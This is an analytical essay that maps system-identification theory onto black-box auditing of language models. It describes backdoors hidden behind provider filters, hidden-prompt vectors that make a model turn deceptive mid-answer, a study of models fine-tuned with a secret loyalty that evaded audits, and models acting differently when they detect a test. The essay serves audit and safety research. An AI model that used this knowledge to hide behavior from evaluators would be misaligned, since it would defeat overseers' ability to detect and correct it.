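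The hidden state has the same problem, because x is twice as large in the first system as in the second. In Villaverde's example, a model of blood sugar, the experimenter measures glucose and the mass of insulin-producing cells but not insulin itself. One unknown parameter sets how fast the cells secrete insulin, and another sets how strongly the body responds to it. Doubling the first and halving the second leaves both measured curves unchanged, so the experimenter cannot use the model to infer insulin levels. Measuring either parameter separately would fix this.

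Other unidentifiable parameters are harmless because the data still determine the quantity the engineer needs. The same model has a constant c for the rate at which glucose disappears without insulin. If a modeler splits it into c₁ + c₂, no experiment can separate the two parts, but someone who knows the secretion parameter can still work out the insulin level. Villaverde also shows that one test can check both parameters and states, by treating each parameter as a state that never changes.

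### When the data are too poor

Structural identifiability assumes perfect, unlimited data, while practical identifiability depends on the data actually available. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) calls a model practically identifiable if the confidence intervals of all its estimated parameters are finite.

They recommend finding those intervals with the profile likelihood. The engineer fixes one parameter at some value, refits all the others, and records the misfit, which is the sum of squared errors after each error is divided by its standard error. Repeating this for many values gives a curve. The 95% confidence interval contains every value whose misfit is within 3.84 of the lowest, the same threshold as in the building study.

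If the curve rises past the threshold on both sides, the data determine the parameter. If the curve is flat, the parameter is structurally unidentifiable, as in the example with b and c, where any b fits equally well once c has been refitted. A curve that crosses the threshold on only one side suggests that the parameter is practically unidentifiable. Say a quantity starts at 1 and decays as e^(−kt), and the only reading, at t = 1, is 0 with a standard error of 0.05. Every k above about 2.3 is acceptable, however large, because the quantity has decayed to nearly 0 by then. Adding an earlier reading of 0.6 at t = 0.1, with the same standard error, narrows k to between about 3.6 and 6.9.

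Wieland and colleagues warn against a popular shortcut, the Fisher information matrix. Because it uses only the curvature of the fit near the best estimate, it can give a finite confidence interval for a parameter whose true interval is unbounded.

An auditor who gets 1,000 answers, all harmless, has a one-sided result too, with an upper limit of about 0.3% on the harmful rate and no lower limit above zero. This is a practical problem, because more queries would lower the upper limit. Losing the constant when a network turns logits into log-probabilities is a structural problem, because more queries would not recover it.

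### Looking for changes that nobody could detect

Each system above that fails structurally has a symmetry, a change of states or parameters that leaves every output the same. In the one-state example, the change multiplies x and b by some number k and divides c by k. In the system with equal decay rates, the change moves an amount from x₁ to x₂.

Borgqvist, Browning and colleagues (2026) turned this into a complete criterion for differential equation models in *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries*. They proved that a parameter is locally identifiable if and only if every such symmetry leaves it unchanged. The same holds for states, and for combinations of states and parameters. In the one-state example, the rescaling leaves a, cb and cx unchanged, so these are the quantities the data can determine.

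The result covers continuous symmetries, which can change a system by as little as one likes. It is only local because it does not cover changes that are not continuous, such as swapping two parts of a system or flipping a sign.

A language model that writes tokens isn't a set of differential equations, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Half of the reasoning carries over anyway. To prove that a question has no answer, an auditor needs to find just one change that alters the answer and leaves every permitted signal alone. Some of these changes are easy to find:

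| What the auditor reads | A change that leaves it the same | What the auditor can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Adding a constant to every logit | Differences between logits |
| Text from a model that always writes its likeliest token | Changing the probabilities but not which token is likeliest | The likeliest token |
| One-word answers to separate queries | Replacing the model with a random mix of two others that has the same average | The average probabilities |
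| Text from a system that blocks some prompts | Changing how the model would respond to the blocked prompts | Responses to all other prompts |

The last row matters most for safety. If a backdoor responds only to a phrase that the provider's filter blocks, the auditor sees the same outputs with or without the backdoor. No number of black-box tests run through that filter can establish whether the backdoor exists.

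The other half of the reasoning, proving that a question can be answered, is much harder to carry over because it means ruling out every undetectable change, including those nobody has thought of. Engineers can do this because they have written down the equations. An auditor of a closed model doesn't have the full equations, so a failed search for such a change is only weak evidence that the question is answerable.

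### How much a network's behavior reveals about its weights

Someone who knows neither the state nor the parameters of a linear system faces a large family of symmetries. Take the example with decay rates 0.9 and 0.5 again, and describe it with the sum z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and the difference z₂ = x₁ − x₂:

z₁(t+1) = 0.7 · z₁(t) + 0.2 · z₂(t)

z₂(t+1) = 0.2 · z₁(t) + 0.7 · z₂(t)

y(t) = z₁(t)

The outputs are identical, but this now looks like a system of two coupled parts that decay at the same rate, with a sensor on one of them. Any invertible matrix T gives another description that fits equally well. This change of basis preserves the rates 0.9 and 0.5, which are the eigenvalues of the new matrix, but not the individual states.

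Prior knowledge removes much of this freedom. In *On Structural Identification*, Travis and Haddock (1981) state that if a system is observable and its inputs can steer it to any state, its parameters are identifiable if and only if no other system is algebraically equivalent to it. Here "other system" has to mean one of the form the engineer has assumed. In the FlexHouse model, most mixtures of air and envelope temperature would violate either the assumed law of heat flow or the assumption that the sensor measures only air temperature.

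Neural networks have less of this freedom because each neuron applies a nonlinear function σ to its own input. Let a single neuron produce y = c · σ(b · u). With σ(x) = x, the pairs b = 2, c = 0.5 and b = 1, c = 1 again give the same output for every u. With the S-shaped function tanh, the first pair gives 0.482 at u = 1 and the second gives 0.762. At u = 0.1 the outputs are 0.0987 and 0.0997, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so an experimenter who tried only small inputs could easily miss the difference.

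Albertini and Sontag proved in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* that two typical continuous-time networks with feedback and the same input-output behavior have the same number of neurons and the same weights, except that the neurons may be in a different order. If the activation function σ is odd, meaning σ(−x) = −σ(x), some neurons may also have their signs flipped. For three neurons and an odd σ, that leaves 48 equivalent descriptions instead of infinitely many.

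For networks that run in steps, Albertini and Sontag proved nearly the same result in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*. Their network has the form

x(t+1) = D · x(t) + σ(A · x(t) + B · u(t)), y(t) = C · x(t)

where D is diagonal, so each neuron may retain part of its own last value. The proof needs these conditions:

- σ is odd and smooth, has a nonzero slope at zero and infinitely many nonzero derivatives there (which excludes polynomials), and flattens out for large inputs. The function tanh qualifies.
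- Every neuron receives external input directly, and no two neurons have equal or opposite input weights.
- Every neuron feeds directly into at least one output.
- The inputs can steer the linear system with matrices A + D and B to any state.
- The network starts with its state at zero.

Albertini and Sontag later removed the last condition for networks without the D term in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*. They also showed that observability has to come first, because if two starting states are indistinguishable, the same weights with either state describe the same behavior, and the description isn't unique.

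Randomly chosen weights almost always meet the conditions on the weights if every connection exists, but most possible connections are absent from a deep network. For example, a neuron in the tenth layer gets no external input directly, so the proof does not apply. According to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019), earlier work suggests that layered feed-forward networks are also unique up to certain symmetries, again under conditions that exclude special cases.

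The size of the remaining ambiguity depends on the network's architecture. Many networks use max(0, x) instead of tanh, which makes b = 2, c = 0.5 indistinguishable from b = 1, c = 1 again, because 0.5 · max(0, 2u) equals max(0, u). In a basic attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, the attention scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse therefore leaves the scores unchanged.

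An auditor who asks only how a model behaves can ignore these symmetries because they don't affect behavior, but they matter for claims about the model's internals. For example, the claim "Neuron 312 is active when the model lies" may be true of one model and meaningless for a separately trained one that behaves the same, because its neurons could be in any order.

### Can an observer reconstruct a language model's state?

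*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applied the engineering definition of observability to language models. It uses "feelings" to mean internal processes that leave no trace in the output. The revised version is titled *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025).

The paper treats the state as a full context window of c tokens, in which each new token pushes out the oldest. It proves that an observer who has read t outputs knows the last t tokens in the window, and knows the whole state once t reaches c. With a four-token window, three outputs reveal three quarters of the state and a fourth reveals the rest. The proof is short because every token that enters the window was an output first. An observer who also knows the starting prompt knows the whole state from the beginning.

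The theorem assumes a deterministic rule for choosing each token, but a random choice would make no difference to someone who reads the result. The two assumptions that matter are that the model feeds back only tokens and that the window contains nothing hidden.

Observability is not guaranteed if a model feeds back vectors of continuous numbers instead of tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that such a model can be built to produce the same output whatever its starting state. Their proof doesn't show that all such models are unobservable, but it gives auditors a reason to ask whether a model does any of its reasoning in vectors that it never turns into text.

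To study the second assumption, Liu and colleagues added a slot for a hidden system prompt that never leaves the context window. They ran two open models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, with 100 one-token system prompts and ordinary sentences from film reviews as the user's input. The models always wrote the most likely next token. The researchers then looked for the largest group of system prompts that all produced exactly the same text.

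| What was hidden | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A one-token system prompt | 35% | 20% |
| An average of ten token vectors, which no text can express | 70% | 15% |
| The setting of a simple hidden memory (20 possible values) | 80% | 30% |

Each percentage is the share of hidden options in the largest indistinguishable group. For one-token prompts on GPT-2, more than 30% of the options remained indistinguishable from one another after 100 tokens of output.

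Better inputs make system prompts much easier to distinguish. Liu and colleagues optimized an input to make GPT-2's outputs differ as much as possible between system prompts, and tested it on 1,000 prompts. The largest group of prompts that remained indistinguishable fell to about 1%, or roughly ten prompts. The optimized input separated the prompts better than all the handwritten ones, including a direct request to print the first token. But it was a continuous vector, which an auditor limited to text couldn't send. It is still an open problem whether a better input would reduce the largest group to one prompt.

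They also built hidden prompts for deception, which were vectors that made a model start with the text it would write for a harmless prompt and then switch. An auditor who stopped reading before the switch would have had no evidence of the deception. In one example, LLaMA-2-7B answered a question about the dangers of language models with the usual explanation, then directed the reader to a suspicious link. Finding such a vector took less than ten minutes on old consumer graphics cards.

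These experiments probably overstate the problem for an auditor who can see more than the model's text. When a model always writes its most likely token, the text leaves out most of what the model computes. If a hidden prompt lowers the top token's probability from 0.7 to 0.6, the text stays the same, but the token's log-probability falls from −0.36 to −0.51.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts give different activations at the last token, with probability one over the random weights from which training starts. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from activations to next-token probabilities. Someone who knows the weights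 could then, in principle, identify the hidden prompt from a complete and exact list of log-probabilities.

The proof assumes that weights and activations have unlimited precision, but computers round them. Nikolaou and colleagues say that quantization, which rounds weights coarsely to save memory, can create collisions. An API that reports only the few most likely tokens also doesn't provide the complete list.

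Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations at every position. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the prompt until the activations match, then moves on to the second. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that takes at most about a million tries, compared with about 10⁹⁴ for testing whole prompts. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies another way to recover prompts efficiently. All of these methods need a copy of the model to test guesses on, so an auditor who receives only a closed model's activations may not be able to decode the hidden prompt, even though the activations contain the information about it.

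### The auditor's problem is the reverse of the engineer's

Engineers often know how a system changes from one moment to the next but don't know its state. An auditor who uses a language model through an API is mostly in the opposite position. They can read much of the token list and know how it grows, but don't know the map p(x; θ) from that list to the next token.

This limits how useful the theorem of Liu and colleagues is for an audit. They conclude that models which work only with text and have no hidden prompts can't be used as Trojan horses. That is correct under their definition, which places the danger in a hidden state, but a company, or someone who has tampered with its training data, can also put a backdoor into the weights. The auditor would then know every token in the context window without knowing that a particular phrase will trigger the harmful behavior.

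Activations give an auditor who lacks the weights partial information about the function the model computes. Someone who has the weights can calculate the activations from the tokens, so measuring them adds nothing new.

An unknown map also leaves much more to estimate than a missing state does. Bacher and Madsen had to estimate 19 parameters, and they could use physics to predict how the house would respond to weather they had not recorded. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, and no comparable law lets an auditor predict its behavior on untried prompts from its behavior on the ones already tried.

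The reversal has exceptions. When the provider withholds its instructions to the model or the model's reasoning, the auditor is missing part of the state as well as the map. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and the API returns only a 50-token answer, the auditor has no record of most of the tokens behind that answer.

Hidden routing between models is another exception. Suppose a provider sends half of all conversations to a model that answers "yes" to some question 20% of the time, and the other half to a model that does so 40% of the time. If the auditor asks the question once per conversation, 30% of the answers are "yes", the same as for a single model with a rate of 30%, so the auditor can't tell the two arrangements apart. If the auditor asks twice in the same conversation, and the two answers are independent for any given model, the mix gives two "yes" answers 10% of the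 time and the single model 9%. The auditor can now distinguish them in principle, but needs more than 3,000 conversations before the difference exceeds twice the sampling error. With log-probabilities, a handful of conversations would be enough, because the value for "yes" would be −1.61 in some and −0.92 in others, while a single model would give −1.20 every time.

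## Designing test inputs that reveal the behavior

A question can pass these checks and still go unanswered, because the checks assume that somebody applies the right inputs. Engineers use the word excitation for how far the chosen inputs bring out all the behavior that the model must describe.

### Why a constant input reveals so little

Take a system with a single state, which the engineer can measure directly:

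y(t+1) = a · y(t) + b · u(t)

If the engineer holds u at 1, y settles at b/(1 − a). This equals 1 both when a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 and when a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The second system responds faster, but their readings are identical once both have settled. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) uses an example like this to show that a constant input reveals only the steady-state gain, the ratio of the settled output to the input.

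If the input now repeats the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, the first system settles into the cycle 0.122, 0.098, −0.122, −0.098, and the second into 0.4, 0.2, −0.4, −0.2. Whenever the input is zero, the next reading is the last one multiplied by a. This gives a = 0.098/0.122 = 0.8 for the first system and a = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for the second, and b can then be calculated.

A single input signal is persistently exciting of order k if no fixed weighted sum of k consecutive values, with weights not all zero, stays at zero throughout the record. A constant input fails at order 2, since each value minus the next is always zero. A repeating pattern in which the first and third of any three consecutive values add to zero passes at order 2 but fails at order 3. According to *Adaptive Control*, estimating n parameters requires an input that is persistently exciting of order n, such as a sum of n/2 sine waves with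 different frequencies. White noise contains every frequency and is persistently exciting of any order. A pseudo-random on-off pattern, like the one that drove the heaters in FlexHouse, comes close to white noise.

For linear systems, engineers know exactly how much excitation is enough. Willems and colleagues showed that if a system has n states and its inputs can steer it to any of them, an input with excitation of order n + L reveals every possible stretch of behavior L steps long. In *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) proved the converse, that an input below that order fails on some such system. With m input signals, the experiment needs at least (n + L)(m + 1) − 1 time steps. Without noise, a system with four states and one input needs at least 17 steps to reveal all its five-step behavior, which also determines its behavior over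 longer stretches.

The guarantee holds only if the inputs can reach the whole system. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2026) note in *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* that no input fixed in advance is sure to work if the engineer's knowledge can't rule out a system with a part the inputs can't reach, along with a continuous range of systems around it.

### Ranking experiments by Fisher information

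When measurements are noisy, two inputs that are both rich enough in principle can still give estimates of very different quality. Fisher information measures how strongly the outputs respond to a small change in the parameters, relative to the noise. For several parameters it is a matrix, whose inverse is the smallest covariance matrix that unbiased estimates can have. Each eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix corresponds to a combination of parameters. An eigenvalue of 100 means the standard error for that combination can be as low as 0.1, and an eigenvalue of zero means the experiment gives no information about it. The constant input above gives a zero eigenvalue, because raising a by 0.01 and lowering b by 0.01 leaves the settled output at 1.

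To rank experiments, engineers reduce M to one number. According to *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014), the two most common choices are D-optimal design, which maximizes the determinant, and E-optimal design, which maximizes the smallest eigenvalue. The two can rank experiments differently. If one experiment gives eigenvalues of 100 and 1, and another gives 9 and 9, the determinants are 100 and 81, so the first ranks higher under D-optimal design. The second is better under E-optimal design, since its worst standard error is 0.33 instead of 1. An engineer who needs one particular parameter may want neither criterion and should look at the error for that parameter instead.

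In most nonlinear problems, M depends on the true parameters, which the engineer is trying to find. Schoukens and Ljung describe the usual solution, which is to run a first experiment, estimate the parameters roughly, and use that estimate to design the next experiment. They also show how much the best input depends on prior knowledge. For a simple first-order system about which the engineer assumes very little, the best input is white noise. If the engineer knows that one time constant describes the whole response, the best input is a single sine wave at a frequency set by that constant.

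The sine wave would give a more precise estimate of the time constant but show almost nothing about behavior at other frequencies, which is a problem if the assumed equations are wrong. Schoukens and Ljung therefore advise against relying on Fisher information alone when structural model errors dominate the noise.

### Outside the region sampled

A linear model with two inputs is a flat plane, so a few points determine it everywhere. A nonlinear model is a curved surface, and Schoukens and Ljung warn that engineers can know nothing about it outside the region they have sampled. They advise against extrapolating unless physical insight provides the shape.

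An experiment can appear to cover the region of interest when it doesn't. In one example, a model of a nonlinear oscillator did well on new data of the same kind it was fitted to. It did much worse on a sweeping input with nearly the same maximum amplitude and power spectrum, because the sweep drove the oscillator into states that the first data had never reached. In another example, engineers fitted two models of a diesel engine's fuel supply to ten minutes of data each. The model fitted to ramps and sweeps made large errors on a signal designed to cover the full operating range, while the model fitted to that signal made only a minor error on the ramps and sweeps. A different type of model was less sensitive to the choice of input, so the errors also depended on the type of model.

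Varying the input may not be enough either. *Some Remarks on Input Choices for Biochemical Systems* describes two chemicals that decay at the same unknown rate. Some inputs reveal that rate, but if the experimenter switches the input from zero to a steady level, the two concentrations stay in a fixed proportion and the reading is the same constant whatever the rate.

A language model is a nonlinear system with no physical equations to guide the choice of prompts. In a linear system, the response to two inputs added together is the sum of the two responses, so a few sine waves can represent all possible inputs. A language model's answers to two prompts do not determine its answer to both pasted together, so no finite set of prompts covers the rest as a set of frequencies does.

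### How often random prompts hit a rare trigger

Suppose that a trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000 prompts, and an auditor draws n prompts at random. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ:

| Random prompts | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

If the model misbehaves on only 70% of the prompts that contain the trigger, the auditor needs about 43,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once.

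Log-probabilities don't help here as they did with the rare dangerous "yes". Only one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the log-probabilities after the others may look entirely normal.

A trigger that is a specific phrase is far harder to find with random inputs. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, three random tokens match a chosen three-token trigger once in about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ tries. Reaching a 95% chance of a match takes 3.8 × 10¹⁴ tries, or about 12,000 years at a thousand per second. Prompts of 100 random tokens have 98 places where the phrase could start, which cuts this to about 120 years, but each further token in the trigger multiplies the time by roughly 50,000. Sampling real text makes common phrases much easier to hit, so whoever plants a backdoor has reason to pick an uncommon one. An auditor who can narrow the trigger down to a list of 1,000 phrases can try them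 all with 1,000 prompts.

### What zero failures can establish

If a model fails at a rate p and trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. The limit is about 10% after 30 trials without a failure and about 0.01% after 30,000.

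If 30,000 random conversations with ordinary users contain no failure, failures probably occur in less than 0.01% of such conversations. At a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 100 failures daily. The limit applies only to the distribution from which the auditor drew the prompts, so it doesn't cover someone who knows the trigger and types it every time.

A random sample of n inputs cannot distinguish between rates far below 1/n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the sample average will almost always be zero whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

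Access to activations can extend the range to rarer events. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often a small model would choose a given token as its most likely next one, for tokens with true rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It fits a probability distribution to the model's final activations, draws samples, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, generates new samples near them, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the samples in each of nine rounds, the estimated rate is 10⁻⁹.

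An older activation-based method tended to overestimate the rates. The new method usually had less bias, but the older one scored better when Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates heavily, as an auditor worried about catastrophes might. Their experiments covered models of one, two and four layers. The estimates still depend on a chosen input distribution and on how well the fitted distribution matches the real activations. If a trigger produces activations unlike any from ordinary text, the fitted distribution may give them the wrong probability.

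### A planted loyalty that audits missed

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how much an auditor needs to know to find a rare behavior. They trained models to have a secret loyalty to a politician (the principal), meaning that the models covertly advanced the politician's interests but otherwise behaved normally. When a user expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would benefit the principal, the models encouraged violence, sabotage or other extreme action.

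The researchers fine-tuned three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some conversations, the model showed the loyal behavior. In others, the extreme intent was missing or the user supported a different politician, and the model refused. On new conversations with both the extreme intent and the right politician, the trained models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it at most 2.5% of the time without the extreme intent and at most 1% with the wrong politician. A fourth model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained only on examples of the loyal behavior and wrongly showed the loyalty in about a fifth of conversations both when the intent was missing and when the politician was wrong.

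Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five "static" techniques, so called because the prompts did not change in response to the answers:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue
- writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad in which the model plans its answer
- dropping the chat format and having the model continue a text about the assistant's secret loyalty
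- starting a conversation and letting the model write both sides of the rest

For each technique, model and level of knowledge, they wrote ten prompts and sampled three answers to each. Another language model flagged suspicious answers, which they checked by hand. The table adds up the results for the four models above and for the three original Qwen models.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Detections, trained models | Detections, untrained models |
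|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 600 | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Also that these can be secret loyalties | 0 of 600 | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | Level 2 plus the activation condition | 0 of 600 | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | Level 2 plus the politician's name | 29 of 600 | 0 of 450 |
| 5 | Both | 62 of 600 | 0 of 450 |

At level 4, asking directly worked best, with 13 detections in 120 answers. The scratchpad technique had none. The level-4 figure may be too high, because Lamerton and Roger report 71 verified detections in total, while the entries in their detailed table add up to 103.

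The zeros are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the thirty answers came from only ten prompts and are not thirty independent trials. Ten failures are consistent with up to 26% of similar prompts working. That limit also assumes the prompts were chosen at random, but Lamerton and Roger wrote theirs by hand.

They also used Petri, a tool in which a language model audits another model by holding whole conversations with it. They ran 20 audits of each model at each level. Up to level 4, Petri's scores hardly distinguished the trained models from the untrained ones. At level 5, they checked the results by hand and found loyal behavior in 40%, 50% and 40% of audits of the three main models, from smallest to largest. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits. An auditor who only counted such answers would have judged the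 untrained model more loyal than the trained one of the same size.

Swapping in other politicians helps distinguish a real loyalty from a general willingness to assist extremists. In a separate static test of the 7-billion-parameter model at level 5, the detection rate was 18% for the true principal and between 4% and 8% for four others. Petri's average scores also set the true principal apart on three of its four measures.

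### Which prior knowledge mattered

The model's behavior was detected at level 4, when the auditor named the politician, but not when the auditor gave only the activation condition. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because a confession counted as a detection only if it included the politician, the condition and the behavior. The model had to supply the name itself at level 3, but the auditor had already supplied it at level 4. However, the untrained models didn't invent the remaining details at level 4, so the name did more than make false confessions easier.

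Knowing the activation condition still helps an auditor search. The behavior appears only with both an extreme user and the right politician, so an auditor who knows the condition could play an extreme supporter of one politician after another. Testing 200 politicians with 20 Petri audits each would take 4,000 audits. An auditor who also had to try 100 possible conditions would need 400,000. Lamerton and Roger consider a full search of this kind too resource-intensive even for a moderately broad list, and suggest starting with the most likely candidates.

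A similar result holds for linear systems. Shakouri and colleagues (2026) show that for a system with one input, knowing a range for each parameter does not relax the requirement of persistent excitation at all. They also show that a planned experiment can guarantee exact identification despite noise only if there are gaps between the candidate systems. A list of politicians to whom the model may be loyal is closer to such a set of candidates than a vague idea that it may be loyal to someone.

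The training data revealed more than the prompts did. Lamerton and Roger trained further models on data in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the conversations were poisoned, meaning they came from the loyalty training set. These models still showed the loyalty in 55% to 65% of suitable conversations, but the static techniques found it only twice in 450 answers at level 4. Another language model rated 100 random conversations from each training mix. Poisoned examples made up 5 of the 7 conversations it found most concerning in the 12.5% mix, 3 of 5 in the 6.25% mix and 1 of 3 in the 3.125% mix.

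Random sampling works here because poisoned conversations are common in the data, even if the trigger is rare in use. When 3.125% of conversations are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of containing at least one. The counts are small, though, and an attacker might be able to disguise the training examples. An auditor also needs access to the data.

### Choosing the next input from the last answer

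Engineers can fix all their inputs in advance or choose each one after seeing the latest reading. For a system with ten measurable states and three inputs, a fixed input sequence that works for every steerable system of this size needs at least 43 steps. An adaptive method can identify such a system in about 13. *Fast identification and stabilization of unknown linear systems* (2022) describes the extra steps as a tradeoff for the convenience of planning ahead. The adaptive sequence is shorter because it suits the system that produced the readings, and it may fail on another.

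Adaptive methods need a measure of how useful the next input will be. *Online greedy identification of linear dynamical systems* (2022) bases this measure on the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix. Such a method selects inputs that will reduce uncertainty about the parameters, even if the resulting outputs look unremarkable.

An auditing agent such as Petri also adapts, since its next message depends on the model's last reply, but its goal is to bring out a behavior described in its instructions. Suppose a loyal model gives a harmful answer to prompt A 50% of the time and an ordinary model 5% of the time, while for prompt B the rates are 90% and 85%. An agent looking for harmful answers would prefer B. An engineer trying to tell the two models apart would choose A, because one harmful answer to A multiplies the odds that the model is loyal by 10, while ten in a row to B multiply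 them by only about 1.8. Petri's result on the untrained small model seems to resemble the prompt B case.

Even with better objectives, an auditor can adapt its inputs only if the replies to earlier ones are informative. Each reading from a steerable linear system can help narrow down its parameters. But Lamerton and Roger trained their models to stay close to the originals in ordinary conversation, so an auditor who is far from the trigger gets almost no hint of where to look next. At level 3, the activation conditions in the instructions even included evidence that the scenario was real rather than a researcher's test. An agent can therefore choose the right politician and the right kind of user and still miss the behavior because the conversation sounds like an audit.

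## Testing a model that reacts to being tested

An engineer who chooses inputs well can still get a wrong answer if the system's own behavior influences those inputs. Bacher and Madsen avoided such feedback in FlexHouse by not controlling the heaters with a thermostat, but engineers can't always avoid it. Enqvist gives the usual reasons in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*: the system may be unstable without its controller, interrupting normal operation may cost too much, or the feedback may be an inherent part of the system.

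Auditors have a related problem when a language model recognizes a test and changes its behavior in response. Engineers' remedies for feedback show what an auditor would need in order to correct for this.

### How feedback spoils an estimate

Take a system without memory, whose output is the input times an unknown number θ, plus a disturbance e:

y = θu + e

A controller works against whatever output it measures:

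u = −ky

An engineer who overlooks the controller plots y against u and reads off the slope. Since the controller always sets u to −k times y, the slope is −1/k whatever θ is, and more data won't change that. With θ = 2 and k = 0.5, the estimate of θ is −2, which has the wrong sign.

Memory alone doesn't solve the problem. *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) shows this with a system of the form y(t+1) = a · y(t) + b · u(t), plus noise. If the controller sets u = −f · y, each step multiplies the output by a − bf. With f = 1, this factor is 0.6 both when a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 and when a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, so an engineer who knows f exactly still can't tell the two systems apart.

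### How engineers get around the feedback

The most common remedy is to add a signal r that has nothing to do with the disturbance, so that u = r − ky. Solving the two equations gives

y = (θr + e)/(1 + θk)

u = (r − ke)/(1 + θk)

Now the slope of y against u depends on how strong r is relative to e. With θ = 2 and k = 0.5 again, the slope is 1.2 if r and e have the same variance, and 1.99 if r has 100 times the variance of e. A strong external signal therefore removes most, but not all, of the bias.

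The joint input-output method removes the rest by treating both u and y as responses to r. In the example, raising r by 1 raises y by 1 and u by 0.5 on average, and dividing the change in y by the change in u gives θ = 2. The engineer needs to record r, u and y, but can do this without knowing the controller.

An engineer who knows the controller can use the indirect method, without measuring u. If y rises by g for each unit of r, then θ = g/(1 − gk), which is again 2. But any error in k leads to an error in θ. An engineer who thinks k is 0.6 when it is 0.5 gets 2.5.

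Sometimes one can even ignore the feedback. Gevers, in *A Personal View on the Development of System Identification*, credits Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung with showing in the 1970s that ordinary fitting of y to u works in many practical situations. According to Enqvist, this requires informative data and a model that can correctly describe both the system and the noise. If the noise model is wrong, the estimate does not match the true system even with infinite data, as *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) points out.

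Another solution for Pelckmans's system is to change the controller partway through. If f goes from 1 to 2, the factor a − bf falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The difference is b = 0.2, so a = 0.8.

All of this works poorly when the controller is very effective. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) shows that estimates are least accurate at the frequencies where control is best. In the system without memory, raising k from 0.5 to 50 reduces the effect of a unit of r on u from 0.5 to 0.01, because the controller cancels nearly everything the engineer adds.

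### A belief that nobody measures

A language model's responses don't usually affect which prompts the auditor sends, except when an adaptive auditing agent such as Petri chooses them. The dependence is mostly inside the model. Some prompts look enough like tests that the model forms something like a belief that it is being tested, and this belief affects its behavior. The auditor records the prompt and the behavior but not the belief.

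Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it believes it is being tested and in 10% when it doesn't. If q is the share of runs in which it recognizes a test, or thinks it does, the overall rate is

q · 2% + (1 − q) · 10%

In an audit where the model recognizes 90% of the runs, this comes to 2.8%. In deployment, where it takes 10% of conversations for tests, it comes to 9.2%. The auditor sees only the 2.8%, which is also what very different models would produce:

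| Misconduct when it believes it is tested | Misconduct when it doesn't | Audit result | Rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 2.8% | 9.2% |
| 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 0% | 28% | 2.8% | 25.2% |
| 3.1% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

The case in the last row could really occur. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may also behave badly because it detects a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. The direction of the error is therefore unknown, so an auditor can't fix the problem by adding a safety margin to the result. Longer audits don't help either, because all four models give the same result however many runs there are.

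Sorting the runs by whether the model mentions a test can suggest an effect that doesn't exist. For example, an audit might run 100 crude scenarios and 100 subtle ones. The model recognizes 95 of the crude scenarios and 20 of the subtle ones as tests. It misbehaves in 1% of crude scenarios and 8% of subtle ones, whether or not it believes it is being tested. Misconduct is then 2.2% in the recognized runs and 7.6% in the others, so the belief seems to matter a great deal even though it has no influence.

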